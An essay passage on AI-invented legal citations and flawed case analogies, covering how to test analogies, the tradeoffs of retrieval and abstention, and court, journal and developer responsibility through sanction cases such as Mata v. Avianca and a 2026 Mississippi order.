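Legal argument theory offers a way to test comparisons. In the pattern that Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe, a lawyer argues that a new case shares factors with a precedent, so an issue should come out the same way. The other side can respond with four critical questions, which apply to the hoist answer as follows:

- *Counterexample:* Did a case with some of the same factors come out the other way? *Farr* did. The claim failed because the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew of its faults.
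- *Distinction:* Does a factor found in only one of the two cases weaken the argument? The customer in *Donoghue* had no chance to inspect the bottle's contents, and the worker could see the cable.
- *Absent factor:* Is a factor that the argument relies on missing from the new case? If the answer had said that neither victim could have known of the danger, this question would have exposed the mistake.
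- *Additional factor:* Does the new case contain a factor that weakens the argument? The worker used the hoist after he noticed the fraying.

The questions overlap, but each gives the reader something specific to look for. They don't supply the answers. The hoist answer doesn't mention *Farr* or why the chance to inspect matters, so the reader must already know both.

A program can answer some of these questions without error if someone prepares the cases for it. The rule-based solver that Zhang and colleagues used to mark the models' answers finds every significant distinction under their rules. But it needs a list of the factors in each case, the side each factor favors, and a map of strong and weak links from factors to legal concerns. Ordinary prose contains none of this in a form the solver can use, and experts had to encode it by hand for earlier systems of this kind. A language model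 could extract the factors from a text, but the solver can't detect what the model leaves out. If the list for *Donoghue* omitted the customer's inability to inspect the bottle, and the list for the hoist case omitted what the worker saw, the solver would find no significant distinction between the two cases.

A model judge can read ordinary prose, and in law its scores often resemble those of experts. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports that a model's scores for appeal judgments in 50 cases correlated strongly with those of four legal experts. *CaseGen* (2025) also found good agreement overall, but concluded that model judges in law still need improvement. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) warns that automated scores may not reflect how lawyers assess quality.

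These results concern scores for legal documents, and a well-written document can get a high score despite one bad comparison, so they don't show that a model can find a misaligned analogy. To judge whether an analogy holds, and not only whether it sounds right, a model needs the facts of both cases and any precedent that the text omits.

### Retrieval and abstention

Retrieval is the most effective way to reduce invented references, but some details can still be wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models with web search got every field right in 50.9 percent of references. A tool that looked up each reference in a reliable database raised this to 78.3 percent.

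Retrieval also takes time and money, and many sources are behind paywalls. Retrieval can replace invented sources with real ones that don't support the claims, as the Llama reports show. In fields such as medicine, a developer can restrict the search to approved sources. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that this lets a system safely decline to answer when those sources don't contain the evidence. But a collection that someone has to approve and update will leave out some useful work.

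Abstention works best when a model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Farquhar and colleagues found that refusing the questions with the highest semantic entropy made the remaining answers more accurate. Suppose a model would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If it declines 30, including 20 it would have gotten wrong, 60 of its 70 remaining answers are right. Its accuracy rises from 70 to 86 percent, but it also withholds 10 correct answers. Declining 30 questions at random would leave its accuracy at about 70 percent.

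Those lost answers matter more to some users than to others. A researcher can look for the reference elsewhere, but someone without a lawyer may miss a deadline because a chatbot refused to discuss it. A partial answer is often better than a refusal. For example, a chatbot could explain the general rule and say that it found no case to support the user's claim.

Retrieval and abstention are harder to apply to analogies than to references. A search may find *Donoghue* and miss *Farr*, and semantic entropy will be low if the model makes the same bad comparison every time. A chatbot that can't find a suitable precedent could still help the worker by asking whether he had a chance to inspect the cable.

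## Who answers for the error

A lawyer who copied the hoist answer into an American court filing would have to answer for *Pellow*. The judge could order the lawyer to explain where the case came from, withdraw it and pay a fine. The newsletter's readers have no comparable remedy, and neither does a worker who gets the same answer straight from a chatbot. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write that organizations routinely use language models without naming anyone who must answer for mistakes, and often without recording how an answer came about or giving people a clear way to get it corrected.

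Responsibility for an error could fall on the person who signs the work, that person's colleagues and employer, the court or journal that accepts it, or the company that built the model. Lawyers face the clearest rules, so much of the evidence comes from them.

### The lawyer who signs

In US federal courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates chatbots. A lawyer who signs or files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. People who represent themselves certify the same thing.

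*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first federal case about references invented by a chatbot. A passenger had sued an airline over an injury, and the airline argued that he had missed a two-year deadline. In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) counts nine nonexistent cases in the reply his lawyers wrote with ChatGPT. Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the lawyers stood by the cases when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

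The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, he found that the truth began to come out only after he ordered one of them to explain himself.

Trusting a reputable product is no defense. A lawyer told a California court that he had relied in good faith on Lexis+ AI, and the judge fined him anyway and made him report the sanction to his state bar. LexisNexis had warned its users to check any citation that came without a link.

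Rodriguez lists more than forty federal decisions that sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 for such errors. The fines ran from $250 to $7,500, and some judges also ordered training or struck out briefs. Orders to pay the other side's legal costs were often much larger. One lawyer who had misused AI in four related cases had to pay $85,567.75.

Rule 11 doesn't fit this problem very well. An opponent who finds an invented case and wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw it. If the other side withdraws it, the opponent can't use the rule to recover the cost of finding it. Judges raise most invented citations themselves, without a motion, and any fine then normally goes to the court. Courts disagree about whether a judge acting without a motion must find bad faith or only a careless inquiry. Rodriguez would abolish the 21-day grace period for hallucinated material, let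 judges award costs on their own initiative, and make carelessness sufficient for sanctions.

### Two sides, four lawyers

The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 8, 2026 concerns a Louisiana lawyer's suit against the city of Aberdeen over legal fees, in which both sides cited invented decisions. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find four cases that the city's lawyers cited or two that the plaintiff's lawyers cited.

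Each side had an out-of-state lawyer, who had prepared the filings with AI tools, and a local Mississippi lawyer, whose signature was on them. None of the four had checked the citations.

The lawyer who wrote the plaintiff's brief said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases. Aycock didn't believe her, and noted that a federal appeals court had recently ruled that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse. The lawyer who wrote the city's briefs had used research software built for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. Her firm's own policy required its lawyers to check the software's output.

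She also stressed that she had stated the law correctly, even if the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted an Alabama judge who had called such a result "a stroke of pure luck". That seems right, for the same reason that the editor who printed *Marsh v. Oakden Cranes* deserved no credit when the case turned out to exist.

Aycock fined the two authors $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her district for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each, removed all four lawyers from the case and reported them to their state bars.

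### Colleagues and firms

The local lawyers in Mississippi were penalized for errors they hadn't written. A rule of their court makes the resident lawyer responsible for the conduct of a case, and Aycock warned against "serving as a rubberstamp". A Delaware judge was more lenient. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

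This is hard to reconcile with the Mississippi decision. Both local lawyers there also took responsibility and reported themselves to the state bar. One of them hadn't seen the filings before they went to the court, although he had let his colleague sign for him on earlier ones.

Courts treat firms inconsistently too. *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a trip-and-fall appeal in which both the lawyer and the firm had to pay. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a court that spared a firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees.

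| Case | Lawyers most directly responsible | Colleagues or firm |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, 2023 | $5,000, shared with the firm | Firm shared the fine |
| Mississippi, June 2026 | $2,500 and $3,500, two-year ban | Local lawyers: $1,000 each, removed from the case |
| Delaware | $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers | Local lawyer: in breach, no fine |
| New York appeal, June 2026 | $8,000 | Firm: $2,500 |
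| Brinsa's example | $2,500 | Firm: no sanction |

When judges spare firms that have policies, they give other firms a reason to adopt them. But having a policy doesn't ensure that anyone checks the work. The lawyer in Brinsa's example chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that some of his quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases. The city's lawyer in Mississippi was a partner at the firm whose policy she ignored. Firms would have a stronger reason to enforce their policies if judges asked whether anyone had followed them.

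Some lawyers think individual sanctions have gone too far. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* criticizes the sweeping penalties in a case about prison conditions, in which lawyers at a prominent firm filed invented citations despite written AI policies. The article argues that the motions stated the law correctly, that the opponent suffered no substantive harm, and that an award of costs would have been enough. The limited harm is a fair reason for a lighter penalty, but the lawyers were still careless.

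### Clients and judges

Sometimes the client bears the heaviest consequences. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer working alone filed documents with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotes three times. According to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla decided that only a sanction that ended the case would be enough. The National Law Review reports that she struck the client's submissions, entered judgment against the client and awarded the other side its legal fees. The client may be able to sue its lawyer, but it would have to hire another lawyer to do so.

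The passenger in *Mata* also lost his claim, which the judge dismissed as too late. His lawyers had a real argument to make, because the appeals court for New York had never decided whether anything could pause the two-year deadline in his case, but they cited invented cases instead. In Mississippi, Aycock had already canceled a trial planned for March. Her order then gave the plaintiff 60 days to find a new lawyer or decide to represent himself, or she would dismiss his case.

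Judges, like lawyers, can rely on fabricated cases. In a Georgia divorce case that Rodriguez describes, the trial court issued an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist. The wife had to appeal, which is the usual remedy for a judge's error, and the higher court fined the lawyer $2,500. In California, Judge Michael Wilner admitted that invented authorities in a brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he tried to read them.

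A judge who does check the citations has to do work that the brief's author avoided. One federal judge complained that a party can produce a fake brief at the click of a button, but the opponent and the court then have to go through it citation by citation. Some courts are trying to move this work back to the people who file. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

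### Authors, preprint servers and journals

arXiv now has a rule for researchers that is somewhat like Rule 11. Tay reports that arXiv may bar authors from submitting papers for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. Examples include hallucinated references and chatbot comments or placeholder data left in the text. After that year, arXiv will accept their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

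Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty in a thread on X and explained it in an interview with *Nature*. A social media thread is a poor basis for a penalty this severe, because authors need to know exactly what would trigger it.

The high standard of proof protects authors from false alarms, but it also limits the rule. Authors sometimes copy invented references from Google Scholar, so a nonexistent work in the bibliography doesn't prove that they used a chatbot. The examples also don't cover citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't contain.

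STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will try a different approach in 2027. Submissions will be public and carry their authors' names, and each will need a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI. The video makes it harder for authors to submit an argument they don't understand, though it can't show that every reference exists.

Many journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, He and Bu compared journals that had AI policies with journals that didn't. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in both groups, and only about one in a thousand of the recent papers they examined disclosed it. Disclosure rules have evidently had little effect on how much authors use AI to write. He and Bu didn't count false references, so we can't tell from their study whether the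 policies made authors check their references more carefully.

Journals also have a duty to correct what they have published. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, publishers had not responded to 98.4 percent of the 2,810 papers in which the *Lancet* audit found fabricated references. Many publishers probably didn't know about the errors until the audit, so this figure doesn't show that they refused to correct them. But someone has to check published papers, because journals catch only a fraction of invented references before publication, as Zhao and colleagues found.

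Publishers have retracted some of the worst cases. Tay mentions a machine learning textbook that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist. Retraction is reasonable when so much of the support is missing. For a sound paper with one invented reference, a correction like the one in the dental journal makes more sense, since a retraction would take good results away from readers. The *Lancet* team wants publishers to screen the papers they have already published and research integrity databases to add a category for fabricated references.

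### Developers

A chatbot's developer can prevent more errors than any one user, yet it rarely answers for an invented reference. Developers usually warn users that answers may be wrong, which leaves the checking to them. The lawyer who trusted Lexis+ AI faced conflicting messages from LexisNexis, which warned of errors but advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

The people a chatbot makes false statements about have a more obvious complaint. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered his children. ChatGPT also generated a false claim that an American law professor had committed sexual harassment, and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. That fabricated reference could harm him even if he had never used the chatbot.

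The privacy group noyb has challenged developers over inaccurate output. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so it may help the Norwegian man, but it wouldn't help the injured worker because an invented court case about hoists isn't personal data.

In the United States, a person in the professor's position might sue for defamation, but developers have good defenses. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. A warning about errors can therefore also protect the developer when users don't check the output.

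A business that uses a chatbot to serve customers may have less protection from liability. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a discount after his flight, but the airline's policy did not allow this. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. He had relied on the airline's own website for information about its prices, and few users of a general chatbot could bring such a simple case.

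Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who coined the term "careless speech", want developers to have a broader legal duty to make their models' output truthful. They found that existing European duties of this kind are limited and mostly cover particular sectors. Where experts disagree about what is true, the three propose that developers settle the question through open, democratic processes. Such disagreement hardly arises over invented references, since a paper either exists or it doesn't, so a legal duty could reasonably start with them.

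Li, Yi and Chen warn that rules focused on accuracy can backfire, because the more a system resembles a factual authority, the more likely people are to rely on it uncritically. This is a good reason to regulate more than accuracy, but it does not justify tolerating invented references.

### Should the signer answer alone?

There is a good case for holding only the signer responsible. A signature identifies a person without anyone having to investigate software. The signer chose to file or publish the document, vouched for it to readers, and could usually have found an invented case within minutes. Spreading responsibility can also weaken it. In Mississippi, for example, the local lawyers left the checking to their colleagues, who relied on their software to do it.

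However, much of what chatbots write goes unsigned. If the worker asks a chatbot directly and acts on the answer, he is the only person in the chain, so holding him solely responsible would make the victim of the error answer for it.

Blaming the signer also leaves other causes in place. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the companies that supply a model, those that build products on it, the organizations that use the products, and the people who oversee them. In the Mississippi case, the city's lawyer got the research software from a Houston designer, her firm adopted it, and she was supposed to check its output. Aycock sanctioned only the lawyers. If the software keeps generating fake Mississippi cases, its next customer may make the same mistake.

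Making developers pay for every false reference would have drawbacks too. Developers can't know whether an answer will end up in a court filing or a school essay, and they might respond by making models decline more questions, which would hurt people who have no lawyer to ask instead.

A better arrangement would keep the signer fully answerable to the court or the reader, but let the signer recover some of the loss from a developer that made false claims about its product. People who use chatbots without a professional should have the same recourse. Consumer protection law may already allow this in some places, though Li and colleagues describe the American rules as a patchwork without coherent safeguards against hallucination.

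### Do sanctions deter anyone?

Rodriguez argues that a penalty deters people when it is certain, severe and swift, and that current sanctions fall short. To illustrate certainty and severity, suppose a lawyer would need two hours, worth $600, to check a brief. If the only penalty is a $5,000 fine, checking saves money on average only if the chance of a fine without it is above 12 percent. If the penalty is the $85,567.75 in costs from the case described above, the threshold falls to 0.7 percent. Damage to the lawyer's reputation or a suspension would lower it further. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026.

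For a long time the number of cases seemed to support Rodriguez. Charlotin's database grew from 149 to 690 cases between June and December 2025, according to *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 by November 23, 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 confirmed and suspected cases by late October.

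But these totals can't show that sanctions failed. Lawyers were using AI more, and nobody knows how many filings they prepared with it, so the error rate may have fallen while the number of errors rose. The database also includes only errors that a court noticed and discussed.

In 2026, however, the number of cases fell. Robert counts 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, not to sanctions. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts, all things considered.

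The decline may be smaller than it looks, because cases can take months to enter the database. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so it must have gained many of the older ones after that. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow as well.

Individual cases show that the threat of a sanction doesn't stop everyone. The lawyer who wrote the plaintiff's brief in Mississippi apologized to Aycock at a hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and that court sanctioned her in April. In New York, Failla wrote that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had dissuaded the lawyer in the trademark case. These cases don't show how often warnings work, because lawyers who heed a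 warning don't appear in a second decision.

Heavier penalties haven't had a fair test either. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) describes an earlier sanction that Aycock imposed in December 2025. That sanction can't have deterred the four lawyers in the Aberdeen case, because they had already filed their briefs. A useful study would compare similar courts with different penalties and estimate how many filings in each involved AI.

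Sanctions may have more effect on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted a mistake faced serious consequences much less often than those who misled the court or shifted the blame. Candor may not have caused the lighter treatment, since lawyers with less to hide may find it easier to be candid. But judges have said they consider candor, and a lawyer who knows this has a reason to correct the record quickly.

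### Comparisons that no rule reaches

These rules seldom cover bad analogies. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The ginger beer comparison in the hoist answer would fit none of those categories, because *Donoghue* exists and the answer describes it correctly. For the same reason, it would satisfy a rule that authorities must exist and be accurately cited.

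Rule 11 covers legal arguments as well as citations, but it allows any argument that is not frivolous. The bar is low because lawyers often ask courts to extend a precedent to new facts, and many of those comparisons fail. Fining every lawyer whose analogy failed would punish ordinary advocacy.

In court, the other side usually exposes a bad analogy. The manufacturer's lawyer would cite *Farr*, point out that the worker had seen the frayed cable, and probably win. The manufacturer has a lawyer with the knowledge and motive to find the difference, but the readers of the union newsletter have nobody to do this for them.

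A decision from the New York Courts (2026) comes close to the boundary between an unsupported citation and an analogy. A litigant asking a Brooklyn judge to excuse a default cited a 1986 case for the claim that courts forgive people without lawyers who misunderstand local procedure. The judge replied that the case involved only companies. The citation was unsupported because the case did not contain the rule. If the filing had argued that a court once excused a company and should therefore excuse an individual, it would have been an analogy, and the judge would have had to decide whether the difference mattered.

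Rodriguez's proposals would go further than current rules. Besides confirming that authorities exist and support the claims, lawyers would have to review any argument written by AI for "logic, clarity, and merit". This would cover the ginger beer comparison, but it would be hard to enforce. A judge can find out in minutes that *Pellow* doesn't exist, but may have to decide the case to tell whether a comparison has merit.

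A judge could more easily ask whether the lawyer had reviewed the argument at all. As with STOC's videos, the lawyer would have to explain in person why the two cases match. That would be difficult for someone who had copied the comparison from a chatbot and never considered whether the worker could see the cable.
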